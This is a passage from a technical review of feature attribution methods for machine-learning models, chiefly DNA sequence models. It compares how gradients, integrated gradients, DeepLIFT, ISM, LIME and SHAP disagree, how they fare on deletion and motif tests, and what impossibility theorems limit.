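feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

The last column below gives the average value for two random rankings of seven features, with k = 5 and random signs.

| Metric | What it counts | Value by chance |
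|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features in both lists | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | the same, if the signs also match | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | top features at the same place in both lists | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, if the signs also match | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | similarity of the whole rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 |

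Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features (k = 5) from each method on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset on whether criminal defendants are at high risk of reoffending. They found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other metrics. Chance alone would produce that pattern. Two lists of five out of seven features always share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6.

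### Rates against contributions

The study compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME, as mentioned earlier, fits a linear function g to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs. Sarpong and Commey write it as a weighted regression, which chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(x with mask z) − g(z)]² + penalty, summed over the masks z.

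The weight π(z) is larger for masks that leave the input nearly intact, and the penalty favours simple functions. The coefficients of g are the scores. KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression without a penalty, using weights that make the coefficients equal to Shapley values.

LIME's weights determine which quantity it measures. Take the redundant pair a + b − ab with both copies present. If all four combinations have equal weight and there is no penalty, LIME gives each copy 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. If the combination with neither copy has a tenth of the weight of the others, each copy gets 0.15. As that weight approaches zero, so does each copy's score, which then equals the removal effect.

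On COMPAS, the gradient-based methods split into two groups. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure rates of change, agreed strongly with each other for every metric and model tested. So did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contributions. Pairs drawn from different groups disagreed strongly.

The models included a logistic regression, for which this result is easier to interpret because the logit is a weighted sum, like the final capital in the investment example. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by weight, while gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero rank them by weight times value. The model has no interactions on the logit scale and no method is approximating anything badly, so the disagreement between the groups comes entirely from the difference in what they measure. It can't be due to the difficulty of finding the true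 explanation, which Krishna and colleagues suggest makes disagreement grow with a model's complexity. They did see similar or stronger disagreement for the neural network.

*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same split in MRI data. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of at least 0.96 with each other, while the plain gradient had a correlation of −0.35 with integrated gradients in one configuration. As the paper warns, two related methods can agree without either being faithful to the model.

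The split was less clear for text and did not hold for images. On a news article classifier, all four gradient-based methods agreed more with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. On a photograph classifier, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels, and the other gradient-based pairs also disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the same network, but they scored whole segments of each image instead of single pixels. Methods that measure the same quantity can evidently still disagree when a map has thousands of small, noisy scores.

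### Five methods on three DNA models

DNA maps have hundreds of such scores. The 2026 audit by Zhou and colleagues compared these maps on models that predict whether a transcription factor binds a sequence. They chose five factors to test different weaknesses. CTCF and MAX have strong motifs and were meant to be easy. SP1 binds in stretches rich in G and C, and TBP in stretches rich in A and T, so a model might predict their binding from composition alone. GATA1 has a short, variable motif of about six letters, which tests how precisely a map can locate it.

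The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, on about 289,000 sequences and kept chromosome 9 for testing. They took motif positions for more than 88,000 sequences from a database of binding sites, though about 84 percent of these were for CTCF or MAX and under 5 percent for SP1 or TBP. Nucleotide Transformer v3 was the most accurate, at 85 to 95 percent depending on the factor. DNABERT-2 was only 58.7 percent accurate for MAX, so its maps for that factor had little successful prediction to explain.

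Zhou and colleagues applied DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. The categorical Jacobian, which comes from work on protein language models, changes the letter at one position and records how the model's predicted letter probabilities change at every other position. This gives a table of couplings between pairs of positions, which they reduced to one score per position by averaging the absolute values of its couplings with all the others. A high score means that a position is strongly coupled to other positions in the model's letter predictions, but not necessarily that it matters for predicting binding.

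The highest rank correlation, averaged over models and factors, was 0.373, between ISM and LIME. The lowest reported was −0.021, between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian. Zhou and colleagues compared the 20 highest-scoring positions using Jaccard similarity, the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either. The most similar pair was DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, at 0.494.

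This last figure is a Jaccard similarity, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Two lists of 20 that share m positions have a similarity of m/(40 − m), so a value of 0.494 in every sequence would mean about 13 shared positions, whereas the paper takes it to mean agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. If the overlap varies between sequences, the average could be as low as 10. Two random lists of 20 from a 500-letter sequence would share fewer than one position on average.

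Both leading pairs fit the idea that methods agree better when they measure similar quantities. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both measure contributions against a reference, while ISM and LIME both alter the input and rerun the model. But no pair, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, had a rank correlation above 0.373 across whole sequences. Zhou and colleagues also compared the methods within each of the 15 combinations of model and factor, and report that no particular model or factor was responsible for the low agreement. So the poor DNABERT-2 model for MAX can't explain it, and measuring similar quantities isn't enough to produce closely matching maps.

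Their example of a CTCF sequence suggests a possible explanation. Integrated gradients put nearly all its score on one sharp peak. DeepLIFT also gave a dominant peak but spread scores across the background. ISM gave a few isolated peaks, and LIME gave a diffuse, noisy map. Maps like the first two can share many of their top positions and still rank the background differently.

### How rankings exaggerate disagreement

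A rank correlation over a whole sequence gives the background most of the weight. Suppose a fraction p of the positions matter, and two maps both put them at the top in the same order. The remaining positions have scores near zero, and their order is random in each map. For a sequence of L letters, the ranks have a variance of about L²/12. The important and unimportant groups differ in mean rank by L/2, which contributes p(1 − p)L²/4 to the covariance between the two rankings, while the random part contributes nothing on average. The rank correlation is therefore about

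[p(1 − p)L²/4] / [L²/12] = 3p(1 − p).

With 20 important positions in a 500-letter sequence, p is 0.04 and the correlation is about 0.12, so the two maps would look almost unrelated even though they agree perfectly on every position that matters. A correlation of 0.373 is therefore weak evidence that ISM and LIME disagree about motifs. Top-k overlap is a better measure for someone looking for motifs, although it has a similar problem when k is larger than the number of positions that matter.

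Ignoring signs can distort the comparison more. Zhou and colleagues ranked positions by absolute score, which they more or less had to do to include the categorical Jacobian, whose scores have no sign. The earlier example of a model that adds 0.1 for every G or C shows the problem. With background frequencies as the reference, each G or C scored 0.06 and each A or T scored −0.04. With many shuffled copies, the scores were about 0.04 and −0.06. The second map is the first with 0.02 subtracted everywhere, so the signed rankings are identical. But when positions are ranked by absolute score, the first map puts every G and C above every A and T and the second does the reverse, so their top-20 lists share no positions.

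Absolute values can also hide disagreement, since scores of 2 and −2 for the same letter become equal.

Koenen and Wright showed that the amount of disagreement on COMPAS depends a lot on how the maps are compared. When they ranked the features within each person, they reproduced the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues had found. When they instead correlated each feature's scores across people, most methods other than the plain gradients agreed well. Changing the reference can add a constant to all of a feature's scores, which reorders the features within a person but doesn't affect a correlation across people. So a large part of the measured disagreement on COMPAS probably comes from such shifts.

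### Deletion and insertion curves

Agreement between maps can't show which one is right, so Zhou and colleagues also tested the maps against the models. A deletion test replaces positions with N, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the predicted probability after each replacement. If the model depends on the highest-scoring positions, the curve should fall quickly, leaving a small area under it. An insertion test starts with a sequence of all Ns and restores the highest-scoring positions first, so a large area is better.

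On CTCF with Nucleotide Transformer v3, deleting positions in the order given by ISM made the probability fall fastest, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. It fell slowest with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. Across most factors, though, integrated gradients had the best areas in both tests, although the areas varied a lot between sequences.

For SP1 and TBP, the deletion areas were close to 1 for every method, meaning that the models kept predicting binding as more of the sequence was replaced with N. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that no method reliably found the features behind those predictions. But the models may be responding to N itself. The CTCF model described earlier, which classified a sequence made entirely of N as a binding site, would do badly in a deletion test under any ranking. A random deletion order, which the paper recommends as a control,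 would help distinguish a poor attribution map from a poor choice of replacement.

Which method scores best also depends on the test. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves this for tests that remove one word at a time. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output changes when that word is removed. If the test ranks words by the same change, occlusion gets a perfect score by definition. Such a test fails on the paper's example review, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", because removing any one of the adjectives may not change the output.

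Deleting features one after another, without restoring them, partly corrects for this. Consider a model with two redundant copies of a motif, a and b, and an unrelated motif c:

f = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c.

| Ranking by | Order of deletion | Output, before and after each deletion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect (0, 0, 0.3) | c, a, b | 1.3, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.825 |
| Shapley share (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | a, b, c | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.725 |

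Ranking by removal effects works better for the first deletion, but ranking by Shapley shares works better over the whole curve. Redundancy might therefore explain why ISM gave the steepest fall on CTCF while integrated gradients usually had the better area, although the audit didn't test for it. In Zhou and Shah's experiment on film reviews, occlusion also lost its advantage when each deleted word stayed out as more were removed. The average drop in the prediction was 0.51 for occlusion, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.61 for SHAP and 0.68 for LIME. It was 0.33 for the plain gradient, 0.22 for a random order and 0.74 for a direct search for the best order.

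Deletion tests favour counterfactual methods over gradients because the tests measure the effects of large changes. Among counterfactual methods, they favour those that alter the input in the same way as the test. LIME's good result is unsurprising, because LIME is fitted to outputs for inputs with many words missing.

Even for a linear model, the replacement value can reverse which methods score best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal when the test replaces features with zero, but that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds uniform random noise. The earlier investment example shows why. Setting each investment to zero reduces the final capital by $105,000 and $10,000 respectively, which ranks them by contribution. Adding up to a dollar to each changes the final capital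 by up to $1.05 and $10, which ranks them by gradient.

They also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier because about 80 percent of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the test mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. Insertion into a sequence of N could easily have the same problem.

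*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that one can design a test to favour a chosen method, for example by having both the test and the method fill in missing features with zeros. One reasonable response is to report a test that disadvantages one's own method. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) does this for models of people's genetic variants. One of its tests resets variants individually, which favours methods that score them independently. The other moves the altered set of variants to the nearest combination found in a real person, which favours the paper's own method. The paper reports both tests and bases its claims on the first.

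### Mutations as the correct answer

*Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) used mutations to define the correct answer. Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues worked with a network that recognises the places where cells start translating RNA into protein. They took 1,195 sequences that it correctly classified as start sites and made 600 single-letter mutants of each, leaving the start codon unchanged. The prediction changed to negative for 18,682 of the 717,000 mutants. They computed importance maps for these mutants and counted a hit if the highest-scoring letter was in the mutated codon. For mutations in the Kozak sequence, the pattern around the start codon, a top score anywhere in that pattern counted.

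The table shows the hit rates of six of the seven methods they tested.

| Method | All mutations | New stop codons | Other mutations after the start codon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Expected gradients | 36.4% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
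| KernelSHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that layer-wise relevance propagation is the most suitable method for this task, but it beats integrated gradients by less than one percentage point. Results differ far more between types of mutation. A new stop codon is strong evidence against a start site, and it is present in the mutant, so a map of contributions can rank it highest, as most methods did almost every time.

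The low scores for other mutations are harder to interpret, because the mutation that changes a prediction may not be the largest contributor to it. Suppose a sequence has a logit of 0.2 despite a feature that contributes −3. A mutation that subtracts another 0.3 lowers the logit to −0.1 and makes the prediction negative. A correct map of contributions still gives the largest score to the −3 feature, and the test counts that as a miss. Scoring maps this way defines importance as counterfactual effect. ISM wasn't among the seven methods, but it would have had a built-in advantage, because one of its substitutions reverses the mutation and is certain to restore the positive prediction.

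### Maps compared with known motifs

Motif positions offer a standard that doesn't depend on perturbing the model. For each annotated sequence, Zhou and colleagues took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the known motif it covered. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median coverage for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For MAX and GATA1 it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, though the categorical Jacobian was nearly zero on GATA1. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods scored close to zero on most sequences.

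A random 12-letter stretch of a 500-letter sequence would cover about 2 percent of a 12-letter motif on average, so the results for the first three factors are well above chance. The failures on SP1 and TBP could come from the maps or from the models. If a model predicts binding from the sequence's share of G and C, a faithful map should not single out the motif. Zhou and colleagues suspect that composition confounded these maps.

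Even a method with a poor median finds the motif in some sequences, so a paper can nearly always show a convincing example. The survey of 3,575 papers suggests this is common. Besides the reliance on a single method, it found that nearly half of the studies judged their explanations by eye, most showed only one to three successes, and 2.81 percent tested their explanations with laboratory experiments. A language model extracted these figures, and its answers matched a manual check of 100 papers 98 percent of the time. The survey covered interpretable machine learning for proteins and gene expression as well as DNA, so the percentages don't describe sequence models specifically.

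Simulated sequences have motifs at known positions. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje started from accessible DNA in five human cell types. They located the motifs, shuffled the rest of each 400-letter sequence, and put the motifs back in their original places. The negative sequences also contained motifs, so a network had to learn combinations and positions as well as the motifs themselves. They then tested how well each method ranked letters inside motifs above letters outside them.

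DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by ISM. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input, although it is designed to correct for saturation. Using more points along the path didn't help. The path itself was probably the cause, because the network's logit sometimes moved away from its final value on the mixtures of letters between the reference and the sequence. For DeepLIFT, the reference mattered more than whether the Rescale or RevealCancel rule was used, and adding shuffled copies helped up to about 20 copies.

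The ranking of methods also depends on the simulation. A method based on Grad-CAM, which gives each filter in a layer the same weight at every position, did well in an earlier simulation with a single TAL1 motif. It did poorly in this simulation, where a motif's importance could depend on its position and neighbours.

Prakash and colleagues give two possible reasons why ISM came second. The first is saturation, where mutating a single letter may not disrupt a motif enough to change the output. The second is that some of the implanted motifs may not matter in their context, in which case ISM's low scores for them were correct but counted against it. The data can't distinguish these explanations. In a simulation, we know where the motifs are, so we can test how useful a map is for finding them, but we don't know which ones the trained network uses. The networks here ranked a random positive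 sequence above a random negative one only 77 to 85 percent of the time, so they probably hadn't learned every relevant pattern. Ablating each motif and rerunning the network would help, although redundancy could hide some of the effects.

The best method differs between these studies. DeepLIFT did best at finding implanted motifs, but it was among the slowest to lower the prediction in the CTCF deletion test, where ISM did best. The studies also used different networks and data, so the tests aren't the only possible cause. Still, a claim that one method is the most accurate means little unless it specifies the test used.

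### The dispute over what disagreement shows

Users who run into a disagreement have little to guide them. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered disagreements in their work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. When shown pairs of conflicting explanations, participants often chose a method for its theory or its publication date, or because its result matched their intuition.

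Zhou and colleagues argue that if the methods recovered the true explanation of a prediction, their results would agree. Because the results differ, someone who uses only one method can't tell whether its map reflects the model or the method. Zhou and colleagues recommend running at least three methods from different categories and stopping if the results strongly disagree, because the explanations are then likely to be unreliable.

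Sarpong and Commey reject this argument's assumption that a prediction has one true importance map. They write that when two methods compute different quantities, such as a plain gradient and a Shapley value, "it would be strange if they agreed". Koenen and Wright, using simulations without interactions, similarly attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the reference.

We think the critics are right that disagreement between methods doesn't by itself show that they are unreliable. Methods chosen from different categories almost certainly measure different things. For two redundant copies of a motif, a removal effect of 0 and a Shapley share of 0.5 are both exact, and a researcher who dismissed the methods because they disagreed would throw away the evidence of redundancy. But this objection doesn't account for all of the audit's findings. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both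 measure contributions, yet they differed on at least a third of their top positions on average. The poor results on known motifs also don't depend on comparing methods.

A removal effect and a Shapley share define importance differently, but the size of their disagreement is a property of the model. With two features and a shared reference, they differ by exactly half the interaction between the features. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far when they say that disagreement between methods with different definitions reflects the choices and not the model.

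## How to interpret a disagreement

The difference between a removal effect and a Shapley share indicates an interaction only if both maps use the same output, features and reference, and the software computed both accurately. Many pairs of maps fail one of these conditions, so it makes sense to check these conditions before inferring an interaction.

### Settings and numerical errors

Two programs may explain different outputs without the user noticing, for example when one defaults to the probability and the other to the logit. They may also display their scores differently. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist on which authors state whether their scores are signed or absolute, and whether they normalised, clipped or smoothed the scores before plotting.

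When a model reads DNA in tokens, two attribution maps may score different units. DNABERT-2's tokens average about 4.6 letters, so its token map scores groups of letters, while a letter-by-letter ISM map scores each letter separately. Suppose the token GATAC has a score of 1. Copying that score to all five letters gives the token a total of 5, which makes long tokens look important, while dividing it gives each letter 0.2. Comparing the maps token by token is safer. With a complete method, adding up the letter scores within each token preserves the overall total. Removal effects don't add up this way, so measuring a token's effect requires replacing the whole token and running the model again.

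Integrated gradients can be badly wrong if it uses too few points. In the earlier saturated model, p = sigmoid(10x), the feature's contribution to the probability is 0.5. Averaging the gradient at x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives 0.25, because these points miss most of the steep part of the curve near zero. Fifty evenly spaced points give 0.475, and the completeness check detects both errors.

That check can't detect noise from too few shuffled references, since the scores for each shuffled copy add up to the right total for that copy. Repeating the calculation with new copies does reveal it. If two runs of one method correlate at r₁, two runs of another correlate at r₂, and the noise is random and independent, then the correlation between the two methods should not exceed about

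√(r₁ × r₂).

With values of 0.6 and 0.9, this limit is 0.73. A correlation of 0.7 between the methods would then be close to the highest possible given the noise, and adding more copies would probably help more than adding a third method.

Sarpong and Commey combine checks like these in a short protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same units, such as letters or tokens.
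2. Compare the references, and how each method represents an absent feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more expensive run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in steps 1 to 3 matches.

The genomics study used shuffled references for DeepSHAP but an all-zero reference for integrated gradients, so its comparison would stop at step 2. Recomputing integrated gradients with the same shuffled references would show how much of any difference came from the choice of reference.

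The protocol assumes that each map depends on what the model has learned. To test this, one can replace the model's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. If the map hardly changes, it didn't reflect what the model had learned. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation among the methods that fail this test, so its disagreement with another method may reveal little about the model.

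### Equally accurate models

Maps can also disagree because they come from different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, kept the test cases for which all five predicted the same class, and compared the rankings of their Shapley values in pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the 93,510 pairs, and about 77 percent of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features.

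The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models but 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the hypothesis class, the kind of function a model can represent. Unlike linear models, trees can represent interactions, so even models that predict the same class every time may reach their predictions differently.

This is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the software. The study calculated Shapley values exactly for trees but estimated them from 1,000 samples for logistic regression, so each tree–linear pair also compared two ways of computing the scores. When the study repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME for every model, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which is also possible. The models agreed only on the predicted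 class, so their probabilities could still differ a good deal.

In another experiment, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. XGBoost's default settings don't use random sampling, so a new seed probably produced the same model, which makes the agreement weak evidence that retraining makes no difference within a class.

The neural network results are more relevant to sequence models. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.552, and 34.4 percent of the comparisons fell below 0.5, compared with 10.0 percent for pairs of tree-based models in the same experiment. Networks that start from different random weights can evidently learn different functions that classify equally well.

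DNA models show the same problem. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) trained 390 networks on simulated DNA with motifs at known places. It kept the 327 that ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one at least 97 percent of the time. For each network, it divided the average attribution score inside the motifs by the average of the ten highest scores outside them. This ratio varied widely among the networks and was unrelated to how well they classified new sequences.

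For real DNA, where no such test is possible, they proposed choosing models by the consistency of their maps. One of their two measures takes the highest-scoring 10 percent of positions in every map and counts the six-letter words found there. With p(w) for the share of word w in these stretches and q(w) for its share in all the sequences, the measure is

Σ p(w) × log[p(w) / q(w)], summed over all words w.

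The sum is close to zero when the high scores fall in random places, because p and q are then nearly equal, and it is large when the high scores keep falling on the same motifs. The second measure is based on recurring patterns in the scores themselves. On the simulated data, both measures broadly tracked the quality of the maps. Among 26 models of real DNA accessibility, the most accurate model didn't have the most consistent maps, and some models that were nearly as accurate had much clearer ones.

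Consistency is a sensible way to choose between models of similar accuracy, but it can favour the wrong one. As Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. A motif whose effect depends on its surroundings also makes maps look less consistent, even if the model has learned that effect correctly.

One can separate the two sources of disagreement by applying two methods to several retrained copies of the model. If the methods differ in the same way on every copy, the disagreement probably comes from what they measure. If each method's map changes from copy to copy, it comes from the training. In the mouse DNA experiment described earlier, retraining changed the ISM maps more than replacing ISM with its gradient-based estimate did.

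Correlated features are a common reason for such changes. If two motifs nearly always occur together in the training data, one copy of the model may learn to use the first and another the second. Zhao and colleagues warn that importance can shift between correlated motifs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a short proof of the problem for rankings of features over a whole dataset. Suppose one good model relies more on feature A and an equally good one relies more on feature B. A single ranking for both models must either contradict one of them or leave A and B tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, retraining made the ranking of some features unstable in 68 percent of the datasets.

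### From pattern to mechanism

With one model, one reference and accurate calculations, the combination of scores suggests how a feature works in the model:

| Situation | Gradient | Removal effect | Insertion effect | Shapley share | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive feature | same | same | same | same | remove it with and without the other features |
| Feature saturated alone | near zero | large | large | large | weaken it step by step |
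| Redundant features | near zero | near zero | large | split | remove them together |
| Cooperating features | large | large | near zero | split | insert them together |

The gradient column is the least reliable. Two cooperating features can also have gradients near zero if the output levels off when both are present. The other three columns depend on the replacement being close to neutral, and random DNA and N are not close to neutral in every model.

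Agreement in all four columns doesn't prove that a feature is additive. Take the model

f = min(1, a + b) + a × c,

with all three features present and a reference of zero. Feature a is redundant with b and cooperates with c. Inserting a alone raises the output by 1, and removing it from the full sequence lowers the output from 2 to 1. Its gradient and Shapley share are also 1. The two interactions cancel, so a looks exactly like an additive feature. The test in the table exposes it. After b has gone, removing a costs 2, and after c has gone, removing a costs nothing.

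### A worked sequence

Here is an invented 40-letter sequence, with spaces around its six motifs:

CACGTG AC GATA CT TGACTCA AC GATA CT CCAAT AC GGAA

An equally invented model gives each motif a strength, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. Let u be the strength of CACGTG, v that of TGACTCA, r₁ and r₂ those of the two GATA copies, and p and q those of CCAAT and GGAA. The output is

f = u + min(2, 6v) + 2 × min(1, r₁ + r₂) + 3 × p × q.

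All the strengths are 1 here, so the output is 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8. The reference has none of the motifs and an output of 0.

| Motif | Gradient | Removal effect | Insertion effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TGACTCA | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First GATA | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second GATA | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| CCAAT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| GGAA | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

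Neither map contains a mistake, but someone with only the gradient map would conclude that the model uses CCAAT, GGAA and, to a lesser extent, CACGTG, while someone with only the insertion effects would rank GATA and TGACTCA highest and miss CCAAT and GGAA.

Suppose we have the table but not the formula. TGACTCA has a gradient of 0 and three other scores of 2, which suggests that it is saturated on its own. Weakening it confirms this, because the output is still 8 at half strength but falls to 7.2 at a strength of 0.2.

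The GATA copies fit the redundant pattern because replacing either one changes nothing, but replacing both lowers the output to 6. CCAAT and GGAA fit the cooperating pattern because inserting either one alone into the empty background has no effect, but inserting both gives an output of 3.

The identical GATA copies in this sequence are easy to pair up, but redundant motifs may look quite different. The table can suggest that a motif has a partner without identifying it. Six motifs form 15 pairs, so removing each pair in turn takes 15 more runs and would find both partnerships here. Running all 64 combinations would also find groups of three or more.

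The sums are a poor test of whether the model is additive. It has an interaction of −2 between the GATA copies and one of +3 between CCAAT and GGAA, but these mostly cancel in the sums. The removal effects therefore add up to 9 and the insertion effects to 7, both close to the total of 8.

### Choosing a quantity for a purpose

The best scores depend on which changes the user wants to predict. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity that makes this explicit. The user chooses a set of changes to the input, uses the scores to predict the effect of each, and averages the squared errors. For example, if two redundant features together produce an output of 1, and the chosen changes are removing the first, removing the second and removing both, the true drops in output are 0, 0 and 1.

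| Score for each feature | Predicted losses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| Shapley share, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.17 |
| Best single score, 1/3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.11 |

If only single removals mattered, scores of 0 would be perfect. But no pair of scores matches all three losses, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1.

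To predict a variant's effect, researchers should therefore run the model on the actual letter change, using the carrier's own sequence where possible. In the worked example, a variant that destroys the first GATA lowers the output only if the carrier's sequence already lacks the second.

Contributions can work well for finding motifs across many sequences, because they give redundant motifs some credit and because noise in one map matters less when a motif recurs in hundreds of others. Programs such as TF-MoDISco, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, collect high-scoring stretches from many maps and group similar ones into motifs. Researchers can then insert these motifs into a range of backgrounds to measure how large their effects are.

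The gradient can shortlist small edits, such as a one-letter change that raises gene activity, with little compute. A 500-letter sequence has 1,500 possible single-letter changes. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank them all, and the model can then run on the top 50. It also helps to run the model on 50 chosen at random from the rest, to check whether the gradient ranked any strong edits too low. If it did, running all 1,500 is usually feasible.

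An auditor needs more than one quantity to determine what a model relies on. In the worked sequence, an auditor who removed the GATA copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model ignores GATA. A better approach is to remove all the features in a hypothesis together, then test whether those features are enough on their own. If the model relies only on the share of G and C, shuffling the sequence should leave its output almost unchanged.

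The signs of attribution scores also need care in an audit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for 116 internal features of a language model by strengthening or weakening the features and measuring the effect. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but almost none with their direction. The weights of a linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

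Part of this result may be explained by the use of one quantity where another is needed. In a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with a positive weight therefore gets a negative score whenever its value is below average, even though raising it would still raise the output. Someone who plans to adjust a feature needs its weight, which is the rate at which the output changes with the feature, and the Shapley value can easily have the opposite sign.

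### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem arises more generally. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. For moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would respond if the input changed.

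A single input is enough to show why. Compare the models

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²,

at x = 1 with a reference of 0. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in each model. But increasing x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. The score is the same, so any rule that reads only the score must treat the two models alike. If the rule answers "the output will rise" with probability h, it is right for f with probability h and right for g with probability 1 − h. These always add up to 1, and a coin toss does equally well.

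The same ambiguity remains when a model has more inputs. If the model adds up a separate function of each input, linearity lets us score each function separately, so each input's score is ambiguous.

The result requires a class of models rich enough to contain both f and g. If we knew the model was a straight line, a score of 1 would imply a slope of 1. The theorems also describe the worst case. They show that a score is compatible with opposite behaviours, but not that a particular trained network behaves in a way that makes its score misleading. But in experiments with trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues found that such methods often did little better than guessing.

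The theorems deal mainly with continuous inputs, whereas a real DNA position has only four possible values. This helps in one special case, when the model is additive and the reference is an equal mixture of the four letters. The score of the letter present is then exactly three quarters of the mean effect of mutating it, as the first section showed, but it doesn't determine the effect of a particular mutation. For example, weights of 2, 1, 0 and 1 for A, C, G and T give an A a score of 1, and so do weights of 2, 0, 2 and 0. Changing the A to a G lowers the output by 2 in the first model and has no effect in the second.

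When features interact, attribution methods can still disagree sharply, even if each feature is simply present or absent. Redundant features and cooperating features can have identical Shapley values, but removing one feature has a very different effect in each case.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so these theorems don't cover it. In the example it is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly predicts the direction of a small enough change, but not necessarily of a large one.

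Other papers sometimes misstate what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both properties. Sarpong and Commey take the result to mean that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorems are about what one can infer from the scores. Two complete and linear methods could agree perfectly and still leave the user guessing about how the model responds to changes.

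Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. Suppose 5 percent of the possible changes to an input would lower the output by more than some threshold. The chance that n random tests miss all of them is 0.95ⁿ, or about 5 percent for n = 60. This holds whatever the shape of the model.

Direct testing is even better than this for a single DNA position, because three runs cover every substitution. Covering every single and double change at two positions takes 15 runs. But the results apply only to the changes tested, so the user has to decide in advance which combinations matter.

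### Averages and consensus

Several researchers have tried to resolve disagreement by combining maps. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scales the scores from three kinds of model to the same overall size and averages them, so scores with opposite signs partly cancel. *WISCA* (2025) gives more weight to explanations of confident predictions and less to scores that conflict. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights that do best on a stated measure of quality. On images, this sometimes combined regions that different methods had highlighted and sometimes dropped a method that had clearly failed. The best weights varied strongly from image to image.

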